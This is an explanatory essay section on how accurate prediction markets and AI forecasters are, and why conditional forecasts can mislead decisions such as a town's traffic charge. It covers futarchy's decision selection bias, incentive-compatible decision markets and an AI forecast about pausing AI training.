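A council that relies on a prediction market or an AI forecaster needs to know how accurate its forecasts are compared with the alternatives. For predicting the effects of the £5 charge, the alternatives are the traffic engineers' spreadsheet and the councillors' own hunches. It makes sense to defer to a forecaster that has clearly beaten these on similar questions. Researchers can judge this fairly well for elections, economic statistics and political events a few months away. They have much less evidence for distant or unusual events, which are often the ones governments most want help with.

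### Markets against polls and simple models

The University of Iowa set up the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1988, where people bet small sums on American elections. In *Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (2008), Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the markets' prices with 964 polls from five presidential campaigns. The prices were closer than the polls to the final result 74% of the time, and their advantage was clear more than 100 days before the vote.

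Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* (2008) that the comparison was unfair. A poll measures how people would vote today, while a market price is a forecast of how they will vote in November, and early leads tend to shrink. Suppose a candidate has 58% in a June poll, and such leads shrank by half in past campaigns. Anyone who knew this would forecast 54%. A market price of 54 would then be a better forecast than the raw poll number, but no better than what an informed reader could work out from the poll. When Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls for the usual shrinkage, their forecasts beat the Iowa prices.

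Other simple methods come close to markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared markets with basic statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for box office takings. The football model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record.

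The blog replies that football leagues work hard to make games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries so that no team can buy all the best players. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home cut its error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half the gain from knowing how good the teams were. The improvement is real, but a council that added a market to a decent traffic model might see its forecast move from 70% to 72% and make the same decision.

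Markets have done better against experts inside companies. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials company. The markets had few traders and small prizes, but the mean squared error of their forecasts was as much as 25% lower than that of the firms' own experts. That is about 13% lower in the units of the football study, since √0.75 is roughly 0.87. Google's employees were too optimistic about their own company, though this and other biases mostly shrank as traders gained experience.

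The most direct test of Hanson's claim for markets came from the Good Judgment Project. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers to forecast 261 world events by either trading in a market or stating probabilities. The market was more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the averages further from 50%, the probabilities from people working in teams beat the market, especially early in long-running questions.

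The traders competed for rankings, not money, so a market with large stakes might have done better. Still, the result weakens the argument that a government needs a betting market to gather what people know. It can also ask people for probabilities, track their accuracy and combine their answers well.

### What the new exchanges tell anyone

Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges that handle billions of dollars in bets each month, are now much larger than the university and company markets. In *Prediction Markets?* (2025), Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Prices favoured the correct outcome in 93% of the markets on PredictIt, an older and much smaller exchange, 78% of those on Kalshi and 67% of those on Polymarket. The exchanges offered different contracts, so these figures don't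 rank them fairly. But prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, which shouldn't happen if traders correct mistakes quickly.

Kalshi does better on economic statistics. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright found that Kalshi's prices predicted headline inflation better than Bloomberg's survey of economists. They also value the exchange because its prices update continuously and show how likely traders think each possible figure is.

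A 2026 review in the magazine Asterisk examined who could learn anything from betting on prediction markets. Its author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with the exchanges. Sports account for about 90% of the money bet on Kalshi, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80% on Polymarket. From roughly 194,000 markets, the author identified 6,797 that might help someone make a decision.

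The markets on wars and other current dangers seem the most useful. Energy traders and shipping companies could use them to follow the 2026 Iran war, often through prices quoted in newspapers. Markets on tariffs also gave importers information they could act on. Most of the betting on economic news was on American interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast.

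Prediction markets did badly on public health. Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 in 2021, but they attracted an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders saw a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and cases soon passed it. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have used the prices.

In the review, heavier trading was linked to greater accuracy only in markets open for at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and then stopped improving. An exchange that makes its money from sports fans is unlikely to attract many traders to a question about a town's traffic, so the council would probably have to pay for its own market or ask an AI forecaster.

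### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The case for AI forecasters rests mainly on ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are about published data such as share prices and interest rates. The other half come from prediction platforms and are about events in the world. Forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome.

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found in its first round that the leading language models did about as well as the median forecast of ordinary people. The Forecasting Research Institute's later report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute projected that models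 would match superforecasters in late 2026, and announced in July 2026 that they probably had.

Harford reports that in October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the institute's Brier Index and the best AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

On this index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The top score, 68.9, is equivalent to a Brier score of (1 − 0.689)², or about 0.097. A forecaster who has the same confidence p in every prediction, and is right that often, has an average Brier score of p(1 − p), which equals 0.097 when p is about 0.89. She would therefore get the top score if she were 89% sure of every prediction and wrong one time in nine. The score for ordinary people is equivalent to being 83% sure and wrong one time in six.

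Easy questions partly account for these figures. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *The Copier Line* that half the questions from prediction platforms had market prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A forecaster who is right 99% of the time on the easy half of her questions can get the same overall score while being right only 76% of the time on the rest. Questions about the effect of a disputed traffic charge are unlikely to be easy, so a council that followed the best forecasters, human or AI, would still have to expect regular surprises.

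Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems match superforecasters. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and that today's AI systems answer none of the same questions. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

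Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without working in teams, though teamwork is part of why they are accurate. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has matched the best that people can do. It matters less to a council that could never afford a team of superforecasters, because the more useful comparison for that council is with ordinary people, and the best AI systems are much more accurate than they are.

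### How much AI adds to a market price

ForecastBench includes the market price with each question from a prediction platform, so a model can do well just by repeating that price. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and the correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the market price would score 70.93 on these questions. Of the 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than that. A system from the company Cassi AI scored 5.67 points above it, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 above. With so many entries, a few would score well by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none had clearly beaten the market. But other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the analysis, so there is a fair case for testing those two without the correction.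 Tested that way, both did significantly better than the market, though the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose language models, using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Newer and larger models added hardly more information beyond the market price than older ones did, while superforecasters added much more in the one round that included them.

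Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The system did as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one meeting is weak evidence that they are more accurate than the market, and anyone who keeps giving 100% forecasts will eventually be wrong.

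The founder of one AI forecasting company, however, told Astral Codex Ten's author that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A system that only copied market prices couldn't have made that profit. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

This matters to the council because most of its questions will have no market. ForecastBench tests some basic models, which lack the specialised systems' tools, with and without the market price. On questions from prediction platforms, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, the latter barely better than a coin flip. A specialised system can search for evidence and should do much better, but before relying on one, the council should ask how it has performed on questions that nobody was betting on.

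### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old human baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In summer 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question.

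Metaculus calculates these points from the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving 70.2% to the right answer when the other side gave 70%. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, which is like 70% against 57%. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as big as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

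In spring 2026, when 173 bots answered 297 questions, the professionals led by 1.25 points. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. That range includes zero but is too wide to show that bots and professionals are equally accurate. The choice of bots also matters. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

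An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that September. The Cup is open to anyone and rewards entrants who answer many questions early, which is easy for an AI that can run continuously. Earlier results show how much participation affects rankings. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 entrants in summer 2025, but only 51 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those.

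de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such contests exhibition matches, but he has changed his mind about the bots. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, one of the companies that build them, and thinks their main advantage is the amount of research they can do. In half an hour an AI system can do analysis that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A system like that could read ten years of council minutes and traffic counts before forecasting the effects of the charge, which no superforecaster would do for $8.

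Even much better AI might not make forecasts much more certain. Astral Codex Ten imagines an event that will happen but that a market puts at 50%, and estimates what probability the best possible AI forecaster would give it. Analogies with earlier advances in forecasting and in chess give answers between 54% and 62%. These are rough guesses, and the blog's author thinks political events may be more predictable than football. But the estimates suggest that an AI able to tell a council what will happen may be a long way off.

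### Distant and rare events

The charge would take a year or two to show its full effects, but most forecasting tests end much sooner. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but most of those resolved so far covered short periods. The questions in Metaculus's spring test had to resolve between January and May.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains why skill at predicting the near future may not carry over to the distant future. Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing what happens and adjusting. They can do this hundreds of times for events a month away, but might do it only twice in a career for events 15 years away. Practice on short-range questions can also teach the wrong lessons for long-range ones. Assuming that things will change more slowly than expected is sensible for the next few weeks,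 but may be a mistake for the next few decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives some evidence on accuracy over about three years. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts. A council with local experts should therefore be slow to ignore them on longer-range questions. Nobody can yet score FutureSearch's forecast of a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040.

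Mistakes about rare events are also hard to detect from scores. As shown earlier, a forecaster who reports f when the true probability is p raises her expected Brier score by (f − p)². If she says 50% when the truth is 60%, the penalty is 0.01. If she says the chance of a flood is 0.1% when it is 1%, the penalty is only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as large, even though she has underestimated the danger by a factor of ten. A town that relied on her flood forecast could decide not to build a flood wall.

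It also takes a long time to catch her. Suppose she makes this mistake about 100 unrelated dangers, each with a true chance of 1%. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happens and her record looks perfect. If one does happen, she can call it bad luck. Governments that want forecasts of disasters will have to judge them partly by the reasoning and by how often similar disasters have happened, because scores alone can't show whether the forecasts are accurate.

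These tests also don't measure whether anyone asked the right question. Good Judgment says that AI systems in its trials wrote questions that were ambiguous or relied on data that didn't exist. The council would also want forecasts of what happens with and without the charge, and AI has a shorter record on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### The failure to predict AI progress

Forecasters have recently done badly at predicting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

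Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most people on his forecasting panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had not expected it to reach 97% until 2030. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales would be running at $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion a year by July.

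Forecasters' largest miss was in mathematical research. The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. As late as summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Todd notes that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September. In November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

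Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so this miss alone wouldn't show that the forecasters were bad. The stronger evidence is that so many of their errors were in the same direction.

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to still don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI. One argument for their view is that the errors were not independent. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If most forecasters did the same, they made one reasonable bet and lost it on mathematics, programming and revenue. That would be a fair defence of their skill, but it would not help a government that had based its AI, education and employment policies on the same bet.

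Todd also made a more easily avoided mistake, which was to expect a model's test scores to keep rising by the same number of points. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% two years after the first score. If the score instead keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. Growth has to slow as scores approach 100%, but early on, going from 2% to 4% is as much of an advance as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

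The boldest forecast is not always the best. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Todd may also have been too optimistic in predicting that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, has been one of the more accurate predictions, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described. Company leaders also predicted fairly well, but they gain when investors believe them, and in 2025 it was hard to tell that their optimism would be nearly right.

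The wording of a question can hide progress that has already happened. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) counts an AI's result on a Millennium Problem only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published the proof. At one point the median answer, from only 14 forecasters, was December 2033. If a government tied a forecast trigger to this question, AI could transform mathematics years before the question resolved.

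These failures matter for Abaluck's plan to pause AI development when forecasts of disaster cross a threshold. He would test his evaluators on new models' release dates and benchmark scores, and forecasters have recently got benchmark scores badly wrong. If the evaluators underestimated how fast AI would progress, they might also see danger too late. For example, if their estimates were a third of the true risk, a 10% threshold would not start a pause until the true risk reached 30%.

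A regulator could compensate for this by lowering the threshold to about 3%, but only if it knew how large the error was. Forecasters who have just learned they were too cautious may correct themselves, as Todd did, and a lower threshold would then stop development too early. Faster progress might also improve safeguards, so an evaluator's error about the speed of AI progress could be larger than its error about the danger. Regulators would have to keep comparing forecasts with events and adjusting the threshold, so people would still have a good deal to decide.

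## Whether conditional forecasts show what a decision would cause

Most tests of forecasters measure how well they predict what will happen. The council wants to know what its decision would change, and even a perfectly accurate forecaster could mislead it about that.

Suppose the large new employer from the earlier example, which would add traffic, has a 50% chance of coming to town. If it comes, the chance that traffic falls by at least 15% is 30% with the £5 charge and practically zero without it. If it does not come, the chance is 80% with the charge and 40% without. The charge helps in both cases, and on average it raises the chance of a fall that large from 20% to 55%.

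Now suppose the councillors will hear about the employer before they vote. They are 90% likely to adopt the charge if extra traffic is on the way and 10% likely if it isn't. A forecaster asked today about traffic with the charge has to allow for this, because nine times in ten a town that adopts the charge will also have the new employer. The conditional forecast with the charge is therefore 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%. Without the charge, it is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 0% = 36%. Both numbers are correct, but a councillor who compares them will think the charge does nothing.

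Statisticians write the causal forecast as P(fall | do(charge)), where "do" means that someone sets the charge without regard to the employer or anything else that might affect traffic. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is two in seven whoever becomes president. The conditional forecasts for the two candidates still differ, because the election result is evidence about the state of the world. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares such markets to observational studies, in which patients who see a specialist may die sooner than other patients because they were sicker to begin with.

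The conditional forecast is still useful to people who plan around the council's decisions. A shopkeeper who hears that the charge has passed should expect heavy traffic, since the vote is evidence that the employer is coming. But the councillors learn nothing about the employer from their own vote. If they rely on the conditional forecasts, they may reject a charge that would have given them what they wanted, even though the decision is still theirs.

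### Two coins

Hanson calls this gap decision selection bias, and the slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* already listed it as a potential problem. It arises when someone decides using information that came out after traders set the price. Dynomight invented an example to show that it can also arise in futarchy, even though the prices themselves determine the decision.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders can buy contracts on either coin that pay $1 for heads. When the market closes, the organisers flip the coin whose contracts have the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other. Since A is slightly more likely to land heads, its contracts ought to cost more.

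In one version, the organisers reveal the truth about B 24 hours before the close. A trader who has bought B at 90 cents then has almost no risk of losing money. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organisers flip it and she gets $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers flip A and she gets her 90 cents back. A user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of B soon rose to about 90%. The final choice was still sound, because by the close everybody knew whether B always landed heads or always landed tails.

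A second version leads to a bad choice. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If they draw a 1, they close the market immediately, and if they draw a 2, they reveal the truth about B. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out. Let b be the price of a B contract, and suppose it is above 60 cents, so that the organisers will flip B if the market closes early. There are three possibilities:

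- The market closes early (50%). The organisers flip B, and the contract is worth 59 cents on average.
- The organisers first reveal that B always lands heads (half of 59%, or 29.5%). The contract pays $1.
- They first reveal that B always lands tails (half of 41%, or 20.5%). They flip A and refund b.

A fair price equals the average of what the buyer gets back:

b = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.295 × 1 + 0.205 × b

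Moving the last term to the left gives 0.795b = 0.59, so b is about 74 cents, which is above 60 cents, as assumed. If the market closes early, the organisers will flip the worse coin.

They lose only one percentage point by doing so, but the error can be larger. If B had a 45% chance of always landing heads, the same calculation would give a price of 0.45/0.725, or 62 cents. Closing early would then mean picking a coin with a 45% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance.

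The council could make the same mistake. Suppose it knows roughly what will happen without a charge, and a neighbouring town is about to publish the results of its own charge. Traders will pay extra for charge contracts because they expect a refund if the results are bad. If the council decides before the results come out, it will be relying on a price set by traders who thought it might wait.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both versions push the price far above 59 cents and that taking such prices at face value would be a mistake. But he thinks real decision makers can avoid the sequence of price, information and decision that causes the problem. *Manifold becomes a battleground* calls the example artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, a real problem that nobody treats as a fatal flaw in elections. It points out that in practice nobody knows that an option has exactly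 a 59% chance of success, or arranges to reveal the truth about only one option just before a decision.

The example doesn't depend on the exact odds, though. Traders will overpay for any option if they expect to learn more about it and think the decision will depend on what they learn. Governments often compare a familiar policy with a new one, and most of the news before the decision is about the new one.

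Manifold users later played rock paper scissors against a single opponent by using a decision market to choose their moves, and won 4–3. This is weak evidence about futarchy, since anyone playing at random would win a best-of-seven match half the time.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson proposes that people with inside information should be allowed to trade. If somebody who knows about the employer trades before the vote, the prices for a fall in traffic will move to about 30% with the charge and zero without it, or to 80% and 40%. Either pair shows that the charge helps. Councillors who traded would be betting on their own decision, which raises the problems discussed earlier. It would be simpler for them to publish what they know. *Decision Selection Bias*, an essay on Hanson's blog, also allows this remedy. Publishing works for a letter from an employer, but less well for a private deal between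 two councillors.

Organisers can also announce exactly when they will decide. If they close the coin market at noon today and reveal nothing before then, a B contract is worth 59 cents and A wins. Hanson would measure prices over a short, known period and pay more for information just before that period, so that traders have no reason to hold anything back.

When nobody knows the right time to decide, Hanson would hold a new market at each possible moment and include waiting as an option. If the organisers of the coin market could wait to learn whether B always lands heads, they would flip B if it does and A if it doesn't. Their chance of heads would then be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%. The extra 15 cents in the price of B came from the chance of learning more, and a separate market on waiting makes that value visible. The council could compare adopting the charge now, rejecting it,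 and reconsidering it in six months. But it would need enough traders for three markets every time, and those traders would have to guess how well later councils would use the new information.

Finally, organisers can make some decisions at random, because a random decision gives no clues about the world. Adopting policies at random could be expensive, so *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market has approved. A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the decision being random, and in the town example they probably would. If the council adopts the charge in half of all cases and a lottery overturns 5% of those, random rejections make up only 2.5 of every 52.5 rejections. An ordinary contract on what happens without the charge would still mostly describe towns with no new employer. A contract that counted only after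 a random rejection would describe towns where the council had approved the charge, but traders would get a refund about 97% of the time and so have little reason to study the question.

These remedies work well for the coins and would suit a decision with a fixed date and few secrets. Hanson also argues that serious bias is rare. He imagines a board that knows exactly what the company's shares would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range of possible values. In his worst case, the traders' best information favours dismissing the chief executive, but the market prices favour keeping her. He shows many other patterns in which this doesn't happen. That is reassuring, but he chose the patterns himself, so we can't tell from them how often real governments face the bad ones. He hopes to run laboratory experiments to find which rules work best.

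### The claim that futarchy is parasitic

A critic argued in 2026 that these remedies don't go far enough, because a market can create the bias without any outside information. He imagines a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in New York for half a billion dollars, which would make the country slightly worse off. Traders might still believe that a market would approve the statue only when the economy was strong, and they would then pay more for contracts that count only if it is approved.

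Suppose the town considers a smaller statue that would lower the welfare index by 2. Good and bad times are equally likely, and without the statue the index will be 70 in good times and 50 in bad. If traders think the market will approve the statue with a probability of 80% in good times and 20% in bad, approval contracts are worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 64, and rejection contracts are worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54. The market therefore approves the statue by a wide margin, though everybody knows it does harm. The critic calls futarchy "parasitic" because traders profit from what they know about the economy while the town pays for the statue.

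This belief is hard to sustain, however. If the prices are 64 and 54 just before the close, traders can see that the council will approve the statue in good times and bad. Approval is then no longer a sign of good times, and approval contracts should fall to 58. A trader who thinks the index would be 60 without the statue can now buy rejection contracts at 54. If her purchases push their price above 58, the council will reject the statue and she will make money. Her plan could fail if other traders took the rising price as a sign of bad news and sold. The false belief could survive only if enough traders kept it despite the chance to profit by abandoning it.

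The argument therefore identifies a real danger but doesn't support the critic's claim that it is the normal result. The argument is most plausible when each trader knows a little about the town's prospects and nobody can tell what the others know. Running an ordinary prediction market on the index at the same time would be a partial remedy. Traders with news about the economy would have a simpler way to profit from it, and the news would reach everyone before the decision.

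The critic's only real-world evidence comes from Ford, where employees traded on how much customers would like new car features if the company tested them. Some prices were too high. Traders may have thought that managers would test only good ideas, or they may have liked the features themselves.

### Why traders might lie

In the cases so far, prices misled people even though the traders were honest. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that Hanson's refunds can also make lying profitable. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy.

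The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she honestly lowers the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, the market will cancel all bets on solar, and she will earn nothing for her correction. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company will choose solar, and the market will cancel her wind forecast and reward her for correcting solar. Her correction improves the expected Brier score by (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9, or 2/9 under the example's rule, which counts both profit and loss. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of 40%.

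She doesn't care which kind of energy the company chooses, and lies only to make sure that her good bet counts. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the general point that anything a trader does in a cancelled market costs her nothing. The trick is easiest for whoever trades last, because nobody can undo it, so announcing the exact moment of decision would make the final seconds more useful to a liar. Averaging prices over a period, as Hanson suggests, would make the trick harder.

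Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can always reward honesty more than lying only if every option has some chance of being taken. They assume that each trader wants to maximise her expected reward from her current forecast, without planning later trades. If the council will never take an option, nobody will find out what that option would have done, so a trader's reward can't depend on whether her forecast for it was true.

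The council also has to divide each reward by the probability it gave the chosen option. Suppose it chooses by a lottery that gives the option with the higher price a 95% chance and the other 5%. A forecast about the less favoured option counts only one time in 20, so the council must multiply the reward for it by 20. An expert who would have expected a reward of s in an ordinary prediction market now expects 0.05 × 20 × s, which is still s. Every forecast is then worth as much as if each option had its own ordinary market, and nobody can gain by influencing the choice.

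Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. To keep students working on every question, the assistant must give each one some chance of being marked and give more weight to those that are rarely marked.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turned the rule into contracts that people can buy and sell. Suppose the lottery has a 5% chance of rejecting the charge, and traffic would have a 20% chance of falling without it. A contract that pays $20 if both happen, and nothing otherwise, is worth 0.05 × 0.20 × $20 = 20 cents. Its price therefore gives the causal forecast of 20%. But the contract has no refund, and the buyer loses her 20 cents 99 times out of 100.

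### The cost of random decisions

Under this rule, the council must sometimes do what neither the voters nor the forecasts supported. If it overrides the prices 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of doing so at least once in 20 decisions.

A lottery might be acceptable for the charge. With prices of 62 and 58, a 5% chance of choosing the worse option lowers the expected index by 0.2 points. A town could treat a random rejection as part of a trial, and residents could vote for the lottery in advance. But it would be hard to defend leaving people in the path of a flood because of a lottery, even if it made next year's flood forecasts more reliable.

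The council can reduce the chance of a bad choice, but the rewards then become more extreme. If it takes the less favoured option one time in 1,000, it has to multiply the reward for that option by 1,000. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, warn that this makes payments highly variable and exposes the market's operator to very large losses.

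Leaving out the multiplier would be worse. The critic who called futarchy parasitic describes a scheme in which bets count only in the 1% of cases decided by a coin flip, while officials follow the prices in most other cases. Suppose the charge would otherwise pass, the car-park owner gains £100,000 if it fails, and councillors follow the prices in 80% of the cases they decide. Keeping the no-charge price high is then worth 0.99 × 0.80 × £100,000, or about £79,000, to the owner. Bets on that option count only 0.5% of the time, so bets that would lose £1 million if they counted have an expected loss of only £5,000. Multiplying payoffs by 200 would raise the expected loss back to £1 million. The critic's example is a good argument against random decisions without scaled payoffs, but it doesn't defeat the rule that Chen and colleagues proved.

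Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can avoid the lottery altogether by asking a single expert to recommend an option and paying her according to the result. If the town paid an adviser for every point on the index, she would have good reason to recommend whatever would raise it most. But the councillors would get a recommendation instead of a forecast for each option, so they would have less to argue about. This method would suit a town better if it had already settled its aims.

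Wang and Pfeiffer's method keeps the forecasts but scores them against something other than the final outcome. For example, the council could run a small private trial of the charge and ask traders to predict its result. It could then pay them whether or not it adopted the charge, so it could always choose the option it thought best. In computer simulations, agents rewarded in this way learned to choose about as well as a statistical model given all their information. The method relies on the trial being a good guide to the real charge and on nobody leaking the result.

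These proofs show that a market with refunds can't guarantee honest forecasts, and that the known ways to guarantee honesty require something else, such as occasional random choices, trust in one adviser or a good early signal. They don't show that ordinary decision markets usually produce dishonest forecasts.

### An AI forecast of a training pause

An AI forecaster that isn't betting doesn't need refunds or scaled payoffs, but it can still treat a decision as evidence about the world. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), FutureSearch asked the language model Claude Opus 5 about a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI in the United States before the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion of damage at 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't.

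According to the model's explanation, the law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and something shocking would have to happen first to change the minds of the president and Congress. The same shock would make serious damage more likely. FutureSearch thinks this was a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question. A policymaker could easily misread the forecast to mean that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

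These numbers are compatible even with a pause that halves the risk. Suppose 90% of the futures in which the law passes begin with a shock, and the chance of a disaster in those futures is 68%. In the other 10%, the pause lowers the chance from 8% to 4%. The conditional forecast is then 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 4%, or about 62%.

The same problem could weaken Abaluck's plan for pausing AI development, in which forecasts also determine when work resumes. An evaluator might give a low estimate of the risk because they assume officials would allow work to resume only after a successful audit. If that estimate automatically ended the pause, work could resume without a successful audit.

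FutureSearch's solution is to give its AI forecaster extra instructions. The forecaster should imagine it is in the room with someone about to decide, and treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It should count all the consequences, including other people's reactions. For a grant, other donors might give because they see the first gift as a vote of confidence. The instructions contain no mathematics or diagram of causes. FutureSearch reasons that good human advisers manage without these, so an AI can too.

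The company calls the results decision forecasts and says they can be trusted to show what a decision would cause only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant facts, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. A foundation considering a grant can usually meet all four conditions.

### Whether a legislature can meet the conditions

FutureSearch warns that forecasters who think about a committee start to wonder what would make it agree, and a legislature, which also has many members, raises the same problem. This is why the AI model imagined a shock. The legislature could partly avoid the problem by asking about a precise event, such as the bill passing tonight with today's wording and no unexpected news beforehand. Individual members could use the answer too. The undecided councillor can combine a causal forecast for the charge with her own estimate of how much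 her vote changes the charge's chance of passing.

Legislators can also give the forecaster a lot of context, including the bill, the budget and the plans for enforcement. This is probably their best protection, because a forecaster who already knows why the legislature is acting has less to infer from its decision to act. If Congress considered a pause after a serious accident, its members could describe the accident and ask for both forecasts to take it into account. If there had been no accident, they could say so. But they may be unable to share secret intelligence, and members often hide their reasons for voting.

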